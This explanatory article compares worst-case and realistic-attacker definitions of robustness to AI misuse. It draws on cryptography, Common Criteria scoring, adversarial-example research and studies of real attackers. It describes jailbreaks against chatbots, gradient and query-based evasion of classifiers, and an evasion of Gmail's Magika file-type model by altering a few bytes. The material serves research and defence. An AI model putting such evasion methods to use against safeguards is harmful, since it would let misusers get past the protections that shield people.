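# Realistic attackers versus the strongest possible attacker in defining robustness to AI misuse

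## Two meanings of "robust to misuse"

Robustness to misuse is how well an AI system withstands deliberate attempts to use it to cause harm. Most research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which increasingly carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions. A model that can explain how a vaccine works may also be able to help someone grow a pathogen, and a developer often cannot tell from a single message whether the person writing it intends harm.

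Researchers use "robust to misuse" in two senses. In the stricter sense, a model is robust if no attacker, however skilled or patient, can break its safeguards. In the looser sense, a model is robust if the people who try to misuse it rarely do much harm with it. A company choosing between two defences can reach opposite conclusions depending on which sense it uses.

Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, which excludes accidents and anything a system does unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, focuses its misuse work on chemistry, biology and hacking, where the harm could be especially large. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping with misuse. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses the term only for technical measures that developers put in place. Developers train models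 to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and ban accounts.

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to help with a request its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work only on particular requests. A universal jailbreak can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most".

The usual measurement is the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of harmful requests) on which an attack works. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a recent example from an industry consortium, tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, first stated plainly and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they failed to understand the disguised requests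 or had learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues also caution against comparing success rates across benchmarks, since the requests, attacks and rules for judging answers differ. Some benchmarks count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless.

A success rate means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. The attacker in the MLCommons test sends one message and sees one answer. They cannot inspect the model's internals or revise their message after seeing the answer. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, describe threat modelling as the first step in securing any system. After examining deployed machine-learning products with millions of users, they concluded that the field had mostly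 been studying the wrong attacker, which agreed with a 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues.

### The worst attack and the average attacker

Both senses of "robust" can be written down in a line. Let S be a safeguard and A the set of attacks that the threat model allows. Write h(a, S) for the harm that follows when someone uses attack a against S, with zero for an attack that fails. The worst-case measure is

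W(S) = the maximum of h(a, S) over every attack a in A.

A safeguard is robust in this sense when W(S) is zero, or low enough to tolerate. The maximal adversary is the strongest attacker the threat model allows, a hypothetical person who knows the defence and finds the attack that does the most damage. Testers approximate this attacker with adaptive attacks, which they design against the specific defence being tested. Their best result is only a lower bound on W(S), because a more skilled tester might have done more damage.

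For the population measure, number the people who try to misuse the system from 1 to N. Let pᵢ(S) be the probability that person i gets past the safeguard, and hᵢ the harm that person does on getting past. Then

E(S) = (1/N) × the sum of pᵢ(S) × hᵢ over all N people.

E(S) is the expected harm per attacker, and multiplying it by N gives the total. If every success does the same harm, E(S) is proportional to the average attack success rate across the population. Calculating E(S) requires knowing how many attackers of each kind there are and what each would do with a success, neither of which is needed to calculate the maximum. A stricter version counts in hᵢ only the harm that would not have happened without the AI system, which the "uplift" models of 2025 try to estimate.

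The MLCommons figure of 18.65% is an average over a list of attacks, and it fits neither formula. Maple and colleagues took their techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and invented none of their own, so they did not search for the best possible attack on each model. They also did not weight the techniques by how many people use them. The figure is useful for tracking models against known techniques, but estimating W(S) or E(S) from it requires further assumptions.

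### Why engineers assume that the enemy knows the system

Planning for a well-informed attacker is much older than computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a good military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, which the correspondents can change, has to stay secret. Kerckhoffs argued that an army that issues code books and devices to many officers risks losing one in every battle, so a cipher that depends on hiding them is useful only to a few commanders-in-chief.

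Some authorities of Kerckhoffs's day held that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher is good enough if breaking it takes about that long. Kerckhoffs found this plausible at first sight but wrong. Some messages keep their value much longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Moreover, once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. His own first requirement, that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, "if not mathematically", is also a standard about effort. He objected to setting the required effort too low and to counting it per message.

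Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), that the enemy knows the system being used. He grants that codebreakers often don't know it, but keeps the assumption because it is "pessimistic and hence safe", and because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. He also distinguishes theoretical secrecy, which concerns an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, from practical secrecy, which concerns how much work it takes to break a cipher. Two ciphers that an unlimited enemy could solve may differ enormously in the work required.

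Computer security already had both ideas in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of the paper's principles, "open design", is that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, since nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. The paper also describes the "work factor", which compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Its example is a four-letter password, which allows 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second gets through them all in under half a second.

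Saltzer and Schroeder questioned how widely the work factor could be applied. Guessing passwords is a systematic search whose length anyone can calculate, but attackers defeat most protections by finding a mistake in them, and the time that takes is very hard to estimate. Jailbreaks look much more like the second case, because nobody can list the possible wordings of a request and work out how long an attacker needs to find one that succeeds. Evtimov and colleagues nevertheless apply the idea to machine learning, arguing that perfect security is usually unattainable but a defender can still make attacks take more effort than they are worth. In their tests, attackers who knew every component of a system seldom succeeded at the first attempt, which suggests that cutting someone off after several failures is useful.

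### Rating a product by the effort needed to break it

Governments have turned the work factor into a scoring system through the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and network equipment. Under the standard's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators look for attacks on a product and give each one points for "attack potential", the effort and resources it requires.

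| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (a day or less) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public information) | 11 (closely held secrets) |
| Access, or "window of opportunity" | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of custom-built equipment) |

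The total places the attack in a band: Basic up to 9 points, Enhanced-Basic from 10 to 13, Moderate from 14 to 19, High from 20 to 24, and Beyond High from 25. A developer chooses in advance which band of attacker the product should resist. If the developer claims High and an evaluator breaks the product with a 21-point attack, the product fails, no matter how many other attacks it withstood.

So the scale keeps the worst-case rule but caps the attacker's effort. In the symbols above, A includes only attacks that require no more effort than the claimed band allows, and the evaluator still looks for the maximum over A. In the methodology's worked example, a login code can have four to six digits, and the evaluator makes the pessimistic assumption that the user picks only four. With no repeated digits and no simple sequences, 5,026 codes remain. A lockout rule limits the attacker to 60 guesses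 an hour, so the average search takes about 42 hours. Because a layman with ordinary equipment can manage it, the attack scores a single point.

Suppose a chatbot jailbreak takes an expert two weeks, using public information, an ordinary computer and an account that nobody is watching. On these scores, it earns 2 points for time and 6 for expertise. The total of 8 falls in the Basic band, and a product with this vulnerability would fail at every level of the standard. Monitoring and account bans would raise the score by making access harder. Common Criteria warns that its point values have no mathematical proof behind them and may need adjusting for each technology. The total is therefore only a rough indication, but it does show that certifiers of security hardware are used to requiring attacks to take much more effort than this one.

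The smartcard version of the scale addresses the problem Kerckhoffs raised about work that an attacker does only once. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) has evaluators score the discovery of an attack separately from its later use, then add the two scores. Someone may need months to find a method that others can follow from a script on the internet. GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips, compares the two versions and adds that remote attacks are of much greater interest than physical ones for connected devices; attacks on online chatbots are also remote.

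Attack potential does not account for the number of attackers. The methodology discusses motivation but states that, except at the extremes, it is difficult to derive a probability of attack from it. A buyer can therefore learn from a Moderate rating roughly what a break would take, but very little about how often to expect one.

### Two invented safeguards

The head count adds information but can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, 990 of them casual attackers and 10 of them experts. Safeguard A stops 99% of the casual attackers and none of the experts. Safeguard B stops 80% of the casual attackers and half of the experts.

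| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Casual attackers who succeed | 9.9 | 198 |
| Experts who succeed | 10 | 5 |
| All successes | 19.9 | 203 |
| Total harm if an expert's success counts 1,000 times as much | about 10,010 | 5,198 |

Safeguard A has an attack success rate of about 2%, against 20% for B, so it looks ten times better by that measure alone. But if an expert's success does 1,000 times the harm of a casual attacker's, A allows nearly twice as much harm as B. A is worse whenever that ratio is above about 38. For a model that could help with a biological weapon, a ratio of 38 between a capable group and a curious teenager seems low.

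A maximal adversary breaks both safeguards. Some experts get past B, so a working attack on it exists, and the maximal adversary finds it by definition. W(S) is 1,000 units for both safeguards, so they tie. These numbers are invented, but real systems can tie in the same way. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported AISI's findings in December 2025 that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, but that its testers, who had once found universal jailbreaks in minutes, were taking longer to find one. A pass-or-fail test of the worst case would not have shown that improvement, but a capped test on the Common Criteria pattern could have.

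The population measure has its own weakness, because its result can depend on people too rare to appear in the data. With the weight still at 1,000, B remains the better safeguard until experts make up fewer than about one attacker in 2,600. At that share, a researcher who studied 1,000 randomly chosen attackers would meet no experts about two times in three, and would then recommend A.

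## Small image perturbations and the first demand for realistic attackers, 2014 to 2018

The dispute over which attacker to plan for reached modern machine learning through image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* reproduces a well-known case in which a model labels an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers called such pictures adversarial examples, and many treated them as a security threat.

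Models that resisted these alterations tended to be less accurate. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that no model had yet resisted them and kept the best accuracy on ordinary pictures. Over the next four years, researchers published dozens of defences and tested nearly all of them under the same rules.

### The norm-bounded game

The attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the kind of data the model normally handles. They may alter it, but only up to a fixed size, and they win if the model gives the altered picture a wrong label. The attacker looks for

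δ_adv = the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the picture, written as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel value. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the whole change, and ε is the largest size allowed.

Most of this research measured perturbations with L∞, one of several possible norms, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If the limit ε is 16 and pixel values run from 0 to 255, the attacker can alter every pixel, but none by more than 16. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used no ε above 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all, and because changes of that size already caused many errors.

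Researchers then score the model by

the average of 1[f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y] over pictures and labels (x, y) drawn from p(x, y).

The model's label is f(x + δ_adv), and p(x, y) is the distribution of natural pictures with their correct labels. The term 1[...] equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this average "adversarial robustness", although it is an error rate, so lower is better. Many papers report its complement, the accuracy under attack.

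The score takes the worst alteration of each picture, then averages over pictures that the attacker did not choose. It therefore differs from the worst-case measure W(S), and Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calls it "not truly worst case" for the same reason. It also differs from the population measure E(S), which averages over attackers, because it doesn't account for who attacks, how often, or what they gain.

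The score is also hard to compute. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large models. Testers instead search for a good δ and hope that it is close to the best. A weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is, and by mid-2018 adaptive attacks had shown this for 18 published defences. It is a warning sign if a defence appears to do better against an attacker with more knowledge or freedom, because a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one.

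### What attackers are free to change

In July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* which real attackers would follow the rules of small-perturbation research. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers, many of which claimed to improve security, and concluded that most of these papers studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Ian Goodfellow, who had done as much as anyone to establish this line of research, was one of the paper's five authors.

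They instead described attackers by their goal, knowledge, order of play and freedom of action. An attacker may want one particular wrong label or any error, and may know everything about the model (the "white-box" case) or only be able to send it inputs and look at the answers ("black-box"). In the usual game the attacker moves second, so the defender must prepare for every attack that anyone might invent later. A defender who sees the attacks first has a much easier task, because they can collect samples and train on them.

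Freedom of action, which Gilmer and colleagues call the action space, receives most of their attention. They distinguish five kinds.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Real or plausible case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
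| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would strike a person as genuine | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Email spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Some attackers care little about subtlety. People watching an illegal stream of the boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a thick border or footage of a television screen. Spammers often make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. In both cases the attacker must get some content past the filter intact, but it does not matter how far the result is from any starting point.

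Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found none. A less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may remain usable for longer. But an attacker who cannot make an undetectable change will make a visible one or start from a different picture.

They add that a norm is a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most pictures it counts as a large change under any of the usual norms. Two altered pictures can also be equally far from the original even though one looks almost untouched and the other badly damaged. Raising ε therefore allows obvious changes as well as subtle ones.

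Five people searched and found no convincing case, which is limited evidence, and they accept that one might still appear. It is harder to dismiss their demand that anyone claiming a security benefit name at least one system that would gain it. Studying the broader attacker also loses little, at least in principle. Every undetectable change to a picture preserves its content, so a defence that withstood all content-preserving changes would withstand undetectable ones too.

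### Easier ways to win

The most popular example in these papers was a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign and crashes because an attacker has made tiny alterations to the sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car's designers must deal with missing signs anyway.

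Several other stories fail in a similar way:

- A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines could alter a licence plate so that software misreads it, but a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would also defeat a human reviewer.
- A pair of patterned glasses might fool the face-recognition system at a guarded door, but a good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard as well.
- A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum, but the bank would reverse the payment sooner if a teller saw that the picture did not match.

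Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor compares the effort needed to defeat a protection with the attacker's resources. The reasoning here is similar, but it compares that effort with the effort the attacker's other options would take, because making one route harder achieves little if an easier one remains open.

Not every attacker wants the easiest method, however. People notice a fallen stop sign and put it back up, so someone who hoped to cause crashes over several weeks might prefer a subtler change. Even that attacker would have no reason to keep the change within a norm bound, because a few stickers or scratches could pass for ordinary vandalism.

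In the simplest attack in the paper, the "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered pictures and waits for the model to get one wrong. Any model with an error rate above zero is vulnerable, including every defended model that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed. Many of the defences made the model less accurate on unaltered pictures and so made this attack easier. A defender who cannot say what the attacker will do may therefore make a system less secure by adding a defence.

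People were already attacking a real product in roughly this way. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judged whether a photograph showed a hot dog, posted pictures on Twitter that it got wrong, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. As far as anyone could tell, the users had no special expertise and no access to the model.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used the leading defence, by Madry and colleagues, which trains a model on attacked pictures instead of clean ones. Nobody had broken it under the L∞ rules, which let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), a model trained with a close variant, which mixes clean and attacked pictures, labelled 93.2% of digits correctly under such an attack.

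The researchers imagined a different attacker, who wants to post intimate pictures of someone on social media without their consent. The victim has to be recognisable, but the picture can look obviously edited. As a stand-in, the researchers required every altered picture to show the same digit as before. They treated all pixels close to the pen strokes as part of the digit and let the attack change the rest freely. The defended model got 0% of these pictures right.

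A cruder attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It used no information about the model's workings or training data, and the model made a mistake after a median of 6 tries.

The 0% is unsurprising, as Gilmer and colleagues say, because Madry and colleagues had designed their defence for small changes. Allowing larger changes under the same norm would not have solved the problem, because a bound wide enough to include the altered pictures would also have included pictures of other digits. The random lines are perhaps more worrying for a defender, since an amateur could draw them.

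### How often attacks must come before a defence pays

If a defence makes a model worse on ordinary inputs and better on attacks, its value depends on how common attacks are. Let q be the share of inputs that are attacks, c the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and a its accuracy under attack, with both accuracies in percent. The model's overall accuracy is then

(1 − q)c + qa.

Suppose a defence lowers c by x points and raises a by y points. Overall accuracy changes by qy − (1 − q)x, which is positive only when

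q > x / (x + y).

The break-even attacker rate is the share of attacks among all inputs at which the defended and undefended models make equally many mistakes. A hypothetical defence that lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 26 points on attacks breaks even at 2/28, or 7.1%. Below that rate, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes.

Gilmer and colleagues print a graph with the same 7.1% threshold for a real defence, adversarial logit pairing (ALP), and credit the graph to Kannan and colleagues, who invented ALP. ALP trains a model to give similar scores to a clean picture and its attacked version. Its inventors tested it on ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 categories. The published accuracies give a different threshold. The undefended figures below come from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016),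 which used the same type of model and the same bound of 16.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.3% | 0.7% |
| With ALP | 72% | 27.9% |

On the published figures, ALP loses 6.3 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains 27.2 on attacked ones, so it makes sense only if at least 18.8% of inputs (6.3/33.5) are attacks. For a break-even rate of 7.1% with the same gain, the loss on ordinary pictures would have to be only about 2.1 points. The graph may have used a less accurate undefended model, but the published figures do not settle this. Kannan and colleagues also give 0.7% as the undefended accuracy under attack, so only the ordinary accuracy is in doubt.

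The share of inputs can differ from the share of users, since one determined person can send thousands of pictures. The calculation also assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If a mistake under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes x/(x + ky). ALP's threshold then drops from 18.8% to about 2.3% when k is 10, and to about 0.2% when k is 100. The value of k could easily matter more than the difference between 7.1% and 18.8%.

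*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the published version of a security workshop talk from around May of that year, presents the same graph and lists further assumptions.

The share of attacks is assumed to stay the same whichever model the defender picks, although in practice a weaker model may attract more of them. The accuracies under attack are also upper bounds, because a better attack might lower them.

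That second warning proved justified within weeks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ALP model that Kannan and colleagues had released, using the same bound of 16. They let their attack take up to 1,000 steps to search for a damaging change, compared with at most 10 in Kannan and colleagues' tests, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%.

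Because no gain under attack remains, y is roughly zero, and the loss of ordinary accuracy is not justified however common attackers are. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their figures came from different models, which they had not released. A break-even rate is reliable only to the extent that the search for the worst attack was thorough.

### Goodfellow's replies

Goodfellow agreed with much of the critique. In the 2018 talk, he described the norm-bounded game as a toy for basic research and compared its role to that of the fruit fly in biology. Its purpose was to let researchers score a model on altered pictures without paying people to label each one, which is slow and expensive. If the change is too small to turn a cat into a dog, the original picture's label still applies. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the right answer, whether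 or not people can see the change.

Goodfellow had hoped that a method which solved the toy problem would also work on harder ones, but the best defences came from training directly on the quantity being measured, and they failed outside the bound. He still thought the research worthwhile. Gilmer and colleagues, who give the same history, report in a footnote his view that it might teach lessons about neural networks that later help security.

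His account fits some of the papers better than others. Kannan and colleagues wrote that realistic attackers would probably use other methods, and that their defence was not enough to secure a real system. But the bound of 16 in 2016 was based partly on what people can see, and many other researchers presented small changes to images as a danger to deployed products.

Gilmer and the other authors disagreed with Goodfellow about errors on ordinary data. They argued that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow dissented in a separate subsection of the paper. He argued that security depends on how easily an attacker can find a mistake, whether it works again, and whether it also fools other models.

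Goodfellow gave the example of the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It produces one altered picture for each starting picture. These isolated points take up no volume in the space of possible pictures, yet most undefended models get them wrong and an attacker can compute them immediately. If two models have the same volume of errors, he would choose the one whose mistakes are harder to find, less valuable to the attacker, or less likely to recur when someone sends the same input twice.

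Goodfellow put numbers on this in 2019, using a more damaging form of the test set attack in which the attacker keeps resubmitting the first picture that works. Take a classifier with an error rate of 2%. An attacker needs 50 pictures on average to find a mistake. If they can send 10,000 pictures, they repeat the mistake for the remaining 9,950, and the error rate over the whole run is 99.51%. For an error rate r and m pictures, the result is approximately

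(m − 1/r) / m.

To keep an attacker's success rate down to 5% over 10,000 submitted pictures, a classifier could make only about one mistake in 10,000 on ordinary data, which may be impossible for many tasks. With enough submissions, the attacker's success rate approaches 100% against any classifier with a fixed, non-zero error rate. Goodfellow concluded that reducing ordinary errors, as Gilmer and colleagues recommended, does not stop this attacker. He proposed models that keep changing after release, so that attackers may not be able to reuse the mistakes they find.

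How much a low error rate helps depends on what an attacker risks by looking for mistakes, and Goodfellow compares two cases. Someone who tries one pair of patterned glasses after another to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance risks arrest each time, so a low error rate deters them unless they can buy the same system and practise at home. Someone trying to get a fake political picture past a detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts and needs only one to pass before spreading it widely, so a detector that is right 99% of the time could do very badly against them.

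So the two positions are closer than they first appear. An average error rate is informative when each attempt is difficult and each success works only once, but much less so when attackers can retry easily and reuse a success. A universal jailbreak for a chatbot is also reusable, though account bans make finding one harder.

### How strong should a realistic attacker be?

Researchers who dropped the norm bound still had to decide how much skill and knowledge to give the attacker. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, proposed a contest with almost no limits on the attacker. Defenders would submit a model that labels a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers would receive its full code and could submit any picture, as long as everyone on a human panel agreed on what it showed. A single confident mistake would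 break the defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

To stop models from abstaining every time, the rules required them to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. Brown and colleagues wanted models that make no confident mistakes, not just models whose mistakes are hard to find. Their attacker is more realistic than the earlier one in what it submits, but knows far more about the target than most real attackers would. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) also started from the objection that real attackers need not keep their changes small, and invited large, visible changes that leave a picture recognisable to people.

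Gilmer and colleagues recommended starting with weaker attackers. A person with no expertise will try the easiest things, such as adding random noise or drawing a line across the picture, and a model that fails against these will also fail against an expert with the same freedom. They suggested testing a defence on kinds of alteration it was not trained on, which avoids the search for an exact worst case. They also urged defenders to consider protections outside the classifier. For example, a social media site can ban someone after the first prohibited upload, and a voice assistant can announce every command it receives.

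Gilmer and colleagues considered earlier work on email spam by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley a model of good practice. Spammers were misspelling the words that filters looked for, and the three researchers built a filter that could handle the misspellings. Gilmer and colleagues thought this work made sense because spammers were using that trick at the time, even though the filter could still fail in the worst case and there was still no perfect spam filter years later.

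## Whether real attackers use researchers' methods, 2018 to 2025

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that attackers have little reason to use small perturbations. At a research seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Six researchers from two universities, Meta and two security companies then looked for evidence of this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022). They concluded that attackers beat machine-learning products with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority.

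### What a gradient attack needs

Most attacks in the small-perturbation research follow a gradient. The gradient of the loss L is a list of the rates, ∂L/∂xᵢ, at which the loss rises as each input value xᵢ increases. An attacker who has this list knows which pixels of a picture, or which bytes of a file, to change and in which direction. They make a small change, compute the gradient again and repeat.

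Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's weights, the internal numbers it learned in training, which many companies keep private. An attacker without them can estimate each entry by changing one value slightly, by an amount h, and seeing how the model's score moves:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x with h added to value i) − L(x)) / h.

A single step done this way on a 299 by 299 pixel colour picture takes about 268,000 queries. Better methods need far fewer, but the attacker must still send inputs and see the outputs. The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains their own model on similar data, computes gradients on it, and hopes the resulting input also fools the target.

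### Phishing pages, spam and a contest

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fraudulent websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the others, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades.

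This sample would miss very successful gradient attacks. It contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A very successful attack would have made the detector classify the page as genuine with high confidence, so the experts would not have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that attackers never compute gradients. In their conference poster, they say that some may do so and call for forensic research that could detect it.

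Their study of Facebook's spam detector helps explain why gradients would be hard to use. The detector has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The top layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few messages reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response also depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may get no usable feedback and may not even know that a machine-learning model was involved.

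The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so the attack that used fewer queries may have taken more time.

Researchers rarely counted the attacker's costs in academic papers. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included the attacker's labour.

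### How much access outsiders get

Whether attackers could use researchers' methods depends on what companies let outsiders access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry, just over half of whom had models in production. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, the two things a white-box attack requires. 34.6% described a system that let outsiders submit inputs, whether or not it also gave them the model.

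The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Published attacks needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
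| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that access tends to be all or nothing, while researchers have concentrated on the middle of the range. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. About 24% of respondents ran such a system (the sum of the last three rows). Grosse and colleagues stress that all six kinds of attack they examined, including this one, are possible against some real products, but they object that researchers often assume attackers can do more than they realistically can.

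Network intrusion detection is one of the fields where gradient attacks look least practical. Intrusion detection systems watch a network's traffic and alert its managers to signs of a break-in. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) point out that an outsider cannot see these alerts, and so cannot get the answers that a query-based attack needs. Many academic attacks also directly alter the measurements that the model receives, such as the size of the largest packet. A real intruder can change only the traffic itself, and has to find traffic that produces the altered measurements and still carries out the attack.

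In experiments, elShehaby and Matrawy also found that regularly retraining a model on recent data could make gradient attacks less effective, even when that data contained no attacks of this kind. Operators retrain anyway because normal traffic changes. The remaining practical attacks are less precise. An intruder can alter traffic blindly, with inconsistent results, or train a substitute model on similar data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes from the same facts that most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and bring little benefit in this field.

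Others have made the argument about AI security as a whole. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) compares a decade of adversarial robustness research, which has yet to show much practical impact, with tests of whether language models can help hackers. It notes that people who want to fool a camera typically do something simple, such as wearing a mask. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and finds that in many of them nobody had a clear reason to attack. But according to the paper, robust models are most useful when thieves have already stolen the data they need for a white-box attack, or when the developer has to give the model to its users, who can take it apart.

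### The Gmail malware filter

Google had put itself in a position much like the second. Scanning every email attachment with the most advanced malware detectors would be too slow, so Gmail uses a small model called Magika to identify the file type and send the file to a suitable scanner. Google had also open-sourced Magika with the same weights Gmail was using. Its developers had warned that it was not built to resist attack. Gmail adopted it anyway because it recognised ordinary files better, and Google reported that this sent 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents.

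Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, used gradients to make Magika, a file-type classifier, mistake one file type for another. They tested seven common formats and made sure every altered file still worked. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they also emailed a malicious PDF between two of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it.

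The 90% figure understates the difficulty of the full attack. Gmail has other checks besides Magika, and getting past them required further changes that could make some recipients less likely to open the file. The researchers demonstrated the attack with one file and do not report any criminal doing the same, so the result does not contradict what Apruzzese and colleagues found about actual attackers. It does show that a gradient attack can work on a very widely used product. Nasr and colleagues argue that such an attack may even be easier here than the usual way to evade a malware scanner, which is to disguise the malware itself through laborious work, but they did not measure the labour involved in either method.

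Nasr and colleagues also answer the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. In a short paragraph in an appendix, they assume that such an attacker would follow the same procedure, but would try random changes and keep the best one at each step. Another point in the paper makes this assumption more plausible. Gradient attacks are good at finding very small changes, but a malware author can use a much less precise random search because a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as harmful as one with 13.

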